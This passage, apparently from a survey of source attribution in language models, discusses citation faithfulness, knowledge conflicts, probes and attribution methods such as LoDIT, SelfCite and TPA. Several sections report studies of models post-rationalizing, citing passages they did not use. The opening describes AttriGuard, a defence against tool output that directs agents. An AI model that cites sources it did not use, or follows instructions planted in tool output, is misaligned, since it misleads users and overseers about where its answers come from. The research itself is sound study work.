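All of this assumes that someone already suspects the response. In a normal answer, the top-ranked passage is usually the one with the relevant fact, so a high score is no reason for alarm. *AttriGuard* (2026) draws a finer distinction for *agents*, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a booking system. It tests whether the user's task would still justify an action if the tools' output could supply facts and details but could not direct the agent. Looking up a flight number in an email and using it would pass this test, but forwarding the email because a line in it says to would fail.

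### Agents and long histories

An agent's context contains more than documents. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides the record of an agent's work into user messages, the agent's thoughts, its tool calls, the results of those calls, and stored memories. Each piece can then be scored for its effect on a later action. Many of the pieces are themselves model outputs, so they raise the same difficulty as the generated text in the previous section. For example, an agent may cancel a booking because of a note it wrote two steps earlier, and that note may be based on a policy document it opened at the start.

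*Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains backwards, finding the sources of the action, then the sources of those sources, and so on. The paper compares this with the ordinary use of ContextCite, which scores the whole history against the final action at once. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tracing backwards raised the share of true sources found from 42% to 86%. Accuracy on the links between steps, measured by F1, rose from 39% to 67%. Results improved for all four models in the study on both sets of customer-service conversations. According to the paper, sparsity may be part of the reason a single pass does badly, since a fit that keeps only a few sources can easily drop the distant ones. Tracing backwards takes more computation, because every step on the chain needs its own set of deletions.

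A single action can also have several correct explanations. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), an agent calls a tool with a reservation number. One auditor asks which policy justified the choice of tool, and another asks where the number came from. The answers are in different parts of the history, and a method that scores the action as a whole mixes them together. The paper therefore makes the auditor's question an input to the attribution. An auditor using ContextCite could partly separate the answers by scoring the tool's name and the reservation number as separate outputs.

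## Citations written by the model

Suppose the town's assistant ends its answer with "The bridge opened in 1934 [2]." A visitor can check the date in document 2, and most visitors would also assume that the date came from there. But document 2 can support the date even if the model got it elsewhere. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document was also in the model's context and causally affected the statement. A faithful citation therefore names a source that is both corroborative and contributive.

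Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name the capital of Germany. One document gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model may generate "Berlin" from its parameters and then attach a document that contains the word, which they call *post-rationalization*. If it attaches the document about the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The output is then identical to that of a model that took its answer from the document, so comparing the answer with the document cannot distinguish the two cases.

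The difference matters most when the model has memorized the wrong year, because it could then cite the tourist leaflet that repeats the mistake instead of a newspaper report with the right year.

### Three ways to produce a citation

Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, sort citation methods by where the citation comes from:

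- **The model writes it with the answer.** The marker "[2]" is then more generated text, and the model may have learned to place it plausibly without tracking what it used.
- **A search adds it afterwards.** Software takes the finished answer and looks for supporting text. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, because the search has no information about how the model produced the answer.
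- **Software derives it from the model's internal signals.** A method called MIRAGE, for example, finds the answer tokens whose probabilities shift most when the documents are missing, and then traces those tokens to parts of the input.

Methods of the last kind usually need extra runs of the model. Albarede and colleagues designed LoDIT to avoid them.

### LoDIT: reading citations from logits

LoDIT puts a label such as AA or BB before and after each document. Whenever the model predicts a token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, including the labels. The model doesn't write the labels in its answer, but LoDIT records their logits and treats the logit of AA as document AA's contribution to the token being written.

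Untrained models favour some labels and positions regardless of what the documents contain. Albarede and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 examples with a combined loss:

L = 0.75 × L_answer + 0.25 × L_labels

L_answer is the usual next-token loss. L_labels is the squared difference between each label's logit and a target value. The target is 4 if the training example cites that document for the sentence, 2 if the document is in the context but not cited, and −2 if it is not in the context.

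To turn token scores into citations, LoDIT cites document k for a sentence of n tokens if

(number of tokens where label k's logit is above 3) > 0.75 × n

LoDIT cites a document for a 12-token sentence only if the document has a high logit at more than nine of the tokens. If document AA has a high logit at 11 tokens and BB at six, LoDIT cites only AA.

The table compares LoDIT with MIRAGE and with the same Llama model fine-tuned to write its own citations. The citation score measures whether the cited documents support the answer. The overall score is the average of the citation score and the scores for answering correctly and for declining questions whose answers are not in the documents.

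| Overall score / citation score | ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | QAMPARI (answers that are lists) | ELI5 (open-ended explanations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoDIT | 70.9 / 82.7 | 47.6 / 41.9 | 48.9 / 53.3 |
| Model writes its own citations | 67.8 / 84.5 | 43.5 / 51.1 | 44.2 / 39.9 |
| MIRAGE | 59.0 / 52.9 | 29.5 / 23.7 | 41.6 / 39.5 |

LoDIT has the best overall score on all three collections, but its citations are better than the model's own only on ELI5. Its lead on the other two comes from better answers and refusals. It takes about 0.4 seconds per ASQA question, compared with 0.8 for a variant that runs the model both with and without the documents.

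Albarede and colleagues' experiments do not establish their claim that the logits capture each document's causal influence. The training targets come from annotations of which documents support a sentence, and the citation score also measures support. Without the training on labels, the overall score on ASQA fell from 70.9 to 55.1, so much of LoDIT's success depends on those annotations. The model may only have learned to recognise supporting documents while it writes. To test causal influence, a researcher would have to change a document and check whether the answer changes.

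### Moving a citation by copying a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again.

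When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had marked the passage as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues take these citations as signs of post-rationalization, because a phrase without factual context doesn't justify citing a passage. But the large difference between random and relevant passages suggests that the model does more than match words. If a passage is already about the world's largest penguin, adding the name could even supply the missing fact.

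Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still in its context.

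Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences in two collections of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a collection based on other web pages. The control rate was zero because the researchers chose passages that the model had not originally cited for the sentence.

The control mattered more when they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, but the rate without the added words was 100%. When only citations for the sentence in question are counted, the copied words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

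Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None was detectably more faithful in its citations than the original model, and one was slightly less faithful on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

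Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since it does contain words from the answer. A moved citation also does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in his article and then cited the wrong passage.

### Changing the fact instead

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the answer itself came from the passages given to the model or from its memory. They took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

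For example, when the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that date, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd.

On 800 questions per model, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the context, so a citation didn't indicate that the model had used its documents.

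These rates depend heavily on the test:

- Moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate.
- An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so the model could still read the true year there. Correcting this lowered the rate for the same model from 18.7% to 8.2%.
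- The largest Qwen model often repeated the false date but objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as using the context. Leaving them out would raise its rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The figures are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues partly because the two tests measure different failures. Copying a phrase tests whether a citation can move to the wrong passage, and changing a fact tests whether the answer follows the passages at all.

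Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original value from every passage. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 35 claims from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the claimed value. A good checker should have caught these mismatches, so the experiment mainly shows that the software overlooks changed numbers.

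Showing readers which claims are supported may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) showed 26 researchers which claims in an answer had evidence behind them. The researchers trusted the model less than when they saw ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much.

### When the model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for the decision whether to cite. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it a one-sentence document that either contained the answer or was similar but about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

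Van Dort and Heuss then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. After each change, they measured how likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, rather than a full stop.

The model starts to form its decision whether to cite before it writes its answer. The first layer strengthens the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this information to the same word in the question. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting one attention head in these layers removed over 60% of the preference for a citation, but no single component could restore most of it. After the model writes its answer, later layers settle the choice between a bracket and a full stop.

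Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors in its decision to cite a document. That representation should matter a great deal if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it. They conclude that the model may instead decide to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside answering. This would help explain why a few copied words can change which document the model cites.

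The evidence for a separate process is incomplete because it does not include a trace of how the model produced the answer. The irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so the model could identify the relevant one by matching names. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. The main experiment used only one document in the input, so it shows how the model decides whether to cite, but not how it chooses between passages.

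Increasing the output of these components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and reducing the output of a related set by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, the same 20% increase raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components thus seem to have much more control over whether the model cites than over whether its citations are accurate.

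### SelfCite: rewarding citations that matter

If rewarding correct answers does not improve citations, developers can reward the citations themselves. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do this with ablation. Let r be a statement, C the context and E the sentences that the model cites for r. The reward is

reward = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C without E)

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough for the model to produce the statement, and the second is low if they are necessary. The citations don't need human labels.

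The model writes ten candidate citations for each statement, and SelfCite keeps the one with the highest reward. SelfCite then fine-tunes the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. At first, the model learned to cite more text rather than better text. SelfCite corrects this by adding random nearby sentences to the original citation when it is shorter than the preferred one, so that length no longer distinguishes the two.

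SelfCite fine-tuned a model that others had already trained to cite, raising its citation F1 score from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100. Choosing among ten candidates again after the fine-tuning raised the score to 79.1. The fine-tuned model's answer accuracy barely changed. Chuang and colleagues want citations to identify the text that the model used, but the F1 score is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supports each statement. The results are therefore good evidence of better support but only indirect evidence of greater faithfulness.

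Ablation gives low scores to passages whose content the model already knows, as in the pandas example earlier. Trinh and colleagues raise this as an objection to SelfCite's rewards. In an invented example of the effect on the reward, the statement has a probability of 0.95 whenever the relevant passage is present.

| | Probability without the passage | Reward for citing it | Reward for citing an irrelevant passage |
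|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the fact | 0.05 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| The model knows the fact | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The right citation still scores higher in the second row, but by 0.11 nats instead of 5.89. A small effect of wording could reverse the order, and fine-tuning would then train the model on the wrong choice just as it would on the right one, because the training pairs record only which citation scored higher.

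Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the relevant documents and found that four attribution methods, not including SelfCite, then ranked the passages in the context differently. Abbas and colleagues tested the two parts of SelfCite's reward as ways to detect answers from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the part that measures whether the citation is necessary averaged 0.59 across six models, and the part that measures whether it is sufficient averaged 0.67.

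A low reward is accurate if the model would have written "1934" without the newspaper report. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model should then cite its own memory or cite nothing, but the visitor would then have no document to check.

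## Separating what the model read from what it already knew

Abbas and colleagues tested citations by putting a false number into the passages and checking whether the answer used it. Their test relies on a *knowledge conflict*, a contradiction between the context and the model's *in-weight knowledge* (information the model can supply from its parameters without finding it in the input). Many other studies have used such conflicts to tell the two sources apart.

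### Which source wins a conflict

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran conflict tests on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets about five other kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays or who wrote a book. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53).

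Some of the models didn't know the fact. When the context contained a false statement about who wrote a book, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters almost never named the real author, but they couldn't name the author without the false statement either. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether they prefer the context. A conflict test needs a control in which the model gets only the question, and Fouilhé and colleagues ran one.

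The outcome also depends heavily on wording. Replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or a similar variant changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of following the context from 29% to 93%. In some Ministral models, the same kind of filler lowered that rate by as much as 39 points.

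How a document presents a claim also affects whether a model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the grass is purple. The model followed this claim in 90% of such prompts when the text called it definite, and in 14% when the text called it an unverified rumor. *Task Matters* (2026) finds that models rely more on a conflicting context when it gives a rationale for its claim or repeats it. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) also tests claims made by the user, and reports that most of 27 models relied on these less than on documents. Other things being equal, a misprint in the town archive would therefore be a more likely cause of the wrong year than the visitor's hint.

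### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting wins discards most of the information in the model's probabilities. A document might raise the probability of "1934" from 0.05 to 0.45 and still lose to "1931". In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) define two scores that use the whole distribution over answers. The *persuasion score* of a context c for a question x is

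ψ(c, x) = Σ_y p(y | x, c) × ln [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. This is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the context leaves every answer's probability unchanged.

The *susceptibility score* of a question is its average persuasion score over all contexts:

χ(x) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, C)

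Here H is *entropy*, the uncertainty about the model's answer, measured in nats. Susceptibility is therefore how much knowing the context reduces this uncertainty, which is the *mutual information* between the context and the answer.

For example, suppose there are two equally probable contexts, one dating a bridge to 1934 and the other to 1952, and the model always gives one of those years.

| | Probability of "1934" with the 1934 context | Probability of "1934" with the 1952 context | Susceptibility |
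|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure bridge | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 nats |
| Famous bridge | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 nats |

For the obscure bridge, p(y | x) is 0.5 for each year, the average over the two contexts. The second equality in the formula holds only with this average. Using the model's answer with no context instead usually gives a larger number, which is no longer the mutual information.

Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, each with 600 contexts and a mix of real and invented people, places and other entities. For at least 95% of the open questions, contexts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than those that did not. Emphatic wording made contexts more persuasive mainly for yes–no questions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones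 for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. That fits the idea that context changes a model's answers less when the facts are familiar, but susceptibility correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often the entity and answer occurred together in the training data.

To save computation, Du and colleagues used the probabilities of the next token instead of those of whole answers. This would fail for the town's bridge if the model splits both "1931" and "1934" into "19" and a second token. A document could then change the answer without affecting the first token, so the document's persuasion score would be close to zero.

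The persuasion score also doesn't measure which way a document moves the model's answers, so a document that confuses the model can score as high as one that convinces it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target, such as the year the document gives.

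### When the two sources agree

Both scores apply to contexts that agree with the model, which conflict tests exclude, but they don't show whether the model took its answer from the context or from memory. Suppose the model gives "1934" a probability of 0.90 without documents, and a newspaper report with the right year raises this to 0.98. Measured against the answer without documents, the report's persuasion score is 0.05 nats. A false report that lowered the probability to 0.10 would score 1.76. The small score correctly shows that the true report changed the probabilities little, but the model could still have copied the year from it.

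A conflict test can't settle this either, because it changes the situation being studied. A model that follows every false statement might still answer from its parameters when the statement is true. Conversely, a model that rejects a false year may have processed the document and favoured its stored answer only because the two differed.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that conflicts between context and stored knowledge are also rare in documents that search systems actually retrieve, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject their context. Augenstein's group also found that false contexts more easily override facts that never change than facts that do. A town would want the opposite, because its assistant should accept new opening hours more readily than a new opening date for the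 bridge.

One alternative is to compare real facts with invented ones, which the model can't have memorised. *MemoReason* (2026) does this with paired factual and fictitious documents. Models seemed slightly more inclined to answer without enough evidence when the document was factual, which would be consistent with filling gaps from memory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### AttriWiki: reading the source from hidden states

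Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid conflicts by building examples in which only one source has the answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names, and three prompts test whether the target model can produce each name without the passage. The rest depends on the result:

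- If any of the prompts succeeds, the name counts as known. GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to supply the name from its parameters. The label is "parametric".
- If all three fail, the name counts as unknown and stays in the passage. GPT-4o-mini removes a different name, so that a missing name doesn't give the label away. The label is "contextual".

The passage then ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The town is called", and the model completes it. Brink and colleagues record the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, and train a *probe* on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal values. Theirs first takes a weighted average of the hidden states h_ℓ over the layers ℓ, and then applies logistic regression:

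h̄ = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ

p(parametric) = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Training sets the layer weights α_ℓ, the vector w and the number b. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

The table gives F1 scores, except in the two rows marked as accuracy. The last four rows show results for the probe or the competing method on datasets unlike AttriWiki.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
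| Classifier that sees only the passage's words | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Probe on the last layer, first generated token | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Probe on all layers, first generated token | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Probe on all layers, last token of the name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| SQuAD, questions with a paragraph (accuracy) | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
| WebQuestions, questions alone (accuracy) | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
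| Conflict prompts | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.793 |
| Conflict prompts, earlier probe | 0.640 | 0.745 | 0.757 |

Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the best score to 0.961. The earlier probe comes from *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), which labels an example by whether the model's answer matches the false statement or the memorised fact. The AttriWiki probe did better on these prompts even though its training data contained no conflicts.

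The results on SQuAD and WebQuestions are limited evidence that the probe can distinguish context from memory, because a probe could label every example correctly just by detecting whether a paragraph was present. Every SQuAD example has a paragraph and the label "contextual", while every WebQuestions example has no paragraph and the label "parametric". To check for this, Brink and colleagues added irrelevant paragraphs to questions the model could answer from memory. The probe classified 92% of the answers as parametric, so it does more than detect a paragraph.

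A harder check used unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the answer. The probe's score fell to 0.724, and the neural network's to 0.541, close to chance. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because the model could have copied the answer from the unrelated paragraph.

When both the paragraph and the parameters could supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as contextual. Brink and colleagues conclude that models mostly use the context in such cases. They may be right, but AttriWiki deliberately contains no examples with both sources, so the 87.1% can't be checked against known labels. The probe may also be responding to the visible answer, as it seems to have done with the unrelated paragraphs.

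Even the "parametric" examples depend on the context, because the passage describes the town whose name is missing, and the model needs that description to determine which name to recall. The probe distinguishes only where the name itself came from, not everything the answer depended on.

### A readable signal need not be a cause

A probe shows that hidden states contain information about the source of an answer, but not that the model uses this information to choose a source. That may not matter for flagging suspicious answers, as long as the probe stays reliable on new questions. It does matter to a developer who wants to make the model rely on its documents by changing this information in the hidden states.

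Shih and colleagues tested the difference using wording that presented a claim as either definite or a rumor. They averaged the hidden states for each wording, using only prompts where the context and the parameters agreed, and subtracted one average from the other to get an "authority" direction. Then, in prompts where the context and the parameters conflicted, they swapped the values along this direction between matched pairs at eight layers. This narrowed the gap between the two wordings in how often the model followed the context, by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Swapping values along random directions did almost nothing. A complete swap would have reversed the gap, a 200% reduction, so the direction accounts for about a third of the effect in Qwen.

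The direction was less useful on other subjects. Shih and colleagues learned a direction from questions about countries and tested it on questions about states, and vice versa. Each direction still separated the two wordings almost perfectly, but changing the hidden states along it at any single layer shifted the choice of source by at most 0.04, while changing the wording shifted it by 0.45 to 0.49. Part of the contrast comes from editing one layer instead of eight. But even with repeated edits, a direction learned from questions about colors closed only 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for a direction learned from questions about materials.

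Brink and colleagues' probe detects a different property, so these numbers don't measure the causal role of the AttriWiki direction. They do show that a direction can be almost perfectly readable and still have almost no effect, so a developer would have to edit this one to test its effect.

### TPA: dividing a token's probability among seven sources

A probe outputs one label, or a probability for it. *TPA* (next token probability attribution; Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources: the query, the retrieved text, the earlier tokens of the answer, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the final normalisation and the initial embedding.

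Each layer of a language model adds two updates to a running list of numbers, one from its attention heads and one from its *feed-forward* part, which processes each position separately and which many researchers associate with stored facts. TPA converts the running list into a probability for the chosen token after every update, and credits each update with the change. In a one-layer model, the calculation for the token "31" might look like this:

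| Stage | Probability of "31" | Change | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.01 | Initial embedding |
| After attention | 0.31 | 0.30 | Divided among the four kinds of text |
| After the feed-forward part | 0.51 | 0.20 | Feed-forward layers |
| After the final normalisation | 0.60 | 0.09 | Final normalisation |

The changes always add up to the token's actual probability, because each stage starts where the previous one ended. With more layers, TPA adds up the changes from all of them.

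Dividing the 0.30 from attention takes two more steps. TPA first calculates how much each attention head raised or lowered the token's logit, and gives head h a share of

exp(Δz_h) / Σ_j exp(Δz_j)

where Δz_h is the head's effect on the logit. It then divides each head's share among the query, retrieved text, earlier answer and current token in proportion to the head's attention weights.

Both steps are questionable. The exponential gives every head a positive share of the layer's total, including heads that had no effect on the token's logit or lowered it. If one of 32 heads raises the logit by 2 and the others have no effect, that head gets only 19% of the credit and the other 31 share the rest. Lu and colleagues chose this rule because dividing credit in direct proportion to the heads' effects becomes unstable when those effects cancel out.

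A different problem with attention weights is that a head can take a lot of information from a position without that information making the token more likely. By the later layers, a position also contains information from elsewhere in the input. Van Dort and Heuss found that information about a name in a document had moved to the same name in the question. A later head that attends to the question could then be using information from the document, which TPA would attribute to the query. The feed-forward share is similarly mixed, since those layers also process information that attention has brought in from the documents.

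The final normalisation gets a share of the credit only because TPA leaves this step out when it calculates the intermediate probabilities. In a similar analysis, Fouilhé and colleagues apply the normalisation at every layer. If TPA did the same, this share would be zero by definition and the credit would go to other sources.

Lu and colleagues use the shares to detect hallucinations. They average the shares separately for nouns, numerals and other parts of speech, which gives 126 numbers per response, and train classifiers on these averages from labelled responses. On the benchmark RAGTruth, TPA had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.80 for three Llama models, slightly higher than earlier detectors. For Mistral-7B it scored 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the next-best method. On a smaller benchmark, Dolly, TPA scored highest for two Llama models, but an older method, ReDeEP, scored higher for the third.

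These are good detection results, but they don't show that TPA divides credit correctly, because a classifier can use any number that tends to differ between true and false responses. For instance, a large normalisation share on numerals was a sign of hallucination in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but of a factual response in the 13-billion-parameter one. A direct test would be to remove the retrieved text and check whether the tokens that TPA credits to it become less probable.

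### WMDP-Cyber++: what happens to context scores after fine-tuning

Methods that score passages by removing them work poorly for facts already stored in the model's parameters, as the pandas example in the first section showed. Trinh and colleagues measured this problem by scoring the same passages before and after adding knowledge to models.

The WMDP-Cyber++ benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from a collection used for fine-tuning and three from a held-out collection. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, then joined the selected ones into a single document while tracking their origins. Without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

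Trinh and colleagues applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM to these two models and to Qwen3 32B. They used *rank-biased overlap* to compare each method's rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and here gives half its weight to the top position.

| Ranking consistency | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
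| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32, so several of these results are barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement could be noise, since ContextCite depends on random deletions and passages with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. Scoring the same model twice would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

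They also measured how well each method's top passages accounted for the benefit of the context in the original models. For Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top passage alone gave 86% of the accuracy gain that all six passages provided, but removing it lost only 25% of the gain. For ContextCite, the figures were 57% and 7%. The passages thus partly duplicated one another even before fine-tuning stored the same information in the parameters.

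The last test measured whether the scores reveal which collection a passage came from. It used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without passages and the original model got wrong. The correct label was "in-weight" for passages from the fine-tuning collection and "in-context" for passages from the other. All four methods were right about half the time, as expected by chance. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

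#### Does this show that the methods fail?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when the context contains information that is also stored in the model's parameters. They argue that a passage that supports the answer still contributes to it when the model has already learned the same fact, so the passage's score should be the same whether or not the model has learned it.

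But removal methods measure whether the output would change without the passage, and after fine-tuning it often wouldn't. In the earlier four-condition example, training on the fact reduced the passage's effect from 4.50 nats to 0.17, and both numbers were correct. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, as they should if the methods work. TokenShapley's changed only slightly, because it compares hidden states instead of removing passages. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a passage is irrelevant.

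The labelling test is weaker evidence. None of the four methods was designed to produce source labels, so Trinh and colleagues added their own rules. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as "in-context" if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the threshold depends on the highest passage score and on how well the model answers without any passages. If the model is certain of the answer without them, a passage needs at least half the top score. If any score is positive, these rules label at least one passage "in-context", even if the model didn't need any passages.

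The test includes only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without any passages, so passages from both collections may be redundant. Even a perfect removal method could then score all six passages near zero, with only noise separating them. Trinh and colleagues also tried every possible cutoff on the two smaller models and still found results near chance. This rules out a badly chosen cutoff as the explanation, but redundancy could still explain the results.

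The labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. Even when a passage is outside the fine-tuning collection, the model may have learned the same fact from the collection or during its original training. A fairer test would include both answers that the model can give only with a particular passage and answers it can give without a passage. Removal scores should separate those two cases, but they would still not show which source the model used when it had the passage and already knew the answer.

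### How training data affects the choice of source

Researchers can be more certain of what a model knows if they train it from scratch on invented facts. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small eight-layer model on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university and field of study. They tested whether the model could recall these facts, whether it could read the same kinds of fact about new people from the context, and which it followed when the context conflicted with what it had learned in training.

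When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use the context. When documents repeated each biography in different words, it learned both, because it could predict the second description from the first. It learned to use the context sooner than it learned to recall facts. But when the context conflicted with what it had learned in training, it almost always followed the context, even about facts it could recall with high confidence.

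This changed when Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the opening paragraph of each document with random values, so that copying from the context was occasionally wrong. As the model's recall improved, it began to favour its own knowledge over the context when the two conflicted. But it also got worse at reading facts about new people, and its accuracy on that task ended at 31.5%.

Making some people much more common than others in the training data raised that accuracy to 84.0%. The model never learned the rare people well enough to stop using the context. When the context conflicted with its parameters, the model now tended to use its parameters for the most common people and the context for the rarest. For rare people, it sometimes followed a false context even though it answered correctly without one, so a conflict test would have missed that it had stored the right fact.

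Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, which favoured the context early in training and their parameters later. The evidence from these real models is only correlational, because nobody varied their training data. The causal evidence comes from the small model, whose training data contained much simpler errors and repetitions than web text does.

Later training can reverse the preference. After fine-tuning on instructions, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorised answer in 18% of conflicts, down from 87%, and Olmo-7B did so in 21%, down from 55%. Kim and colleagues suggest putting more errors in the fine-tuning contexts for a model that will search the open web and fewer for one that will use a carefully edited archive. Instruction tuning in general has less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Ministral models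 gave memorised answers 21 percentage points more often than the base versions, while further training of the Qwen3 models lowered the rate by 13 points.

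## Estimating the influence of training examples

Kim and colleagues could control what their model knew because it was small enough to train from scratch repeatedly. The developers of the town's assistant can't retrain it repeatedly, so if the archivist suspects that it learned the wrong year from one web page in its training data, the developers have to estimate what it would have answered without that page.

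Write z for the page. In the notation from earlier, its effect on the answer is

effect of z = ln p(y | x, c, D, r) − ln p(y | x, c, D without z, r)

This is a leave-one-out effect, like those for retrieved passages, but the second term requires a model that doesn't exist yet.

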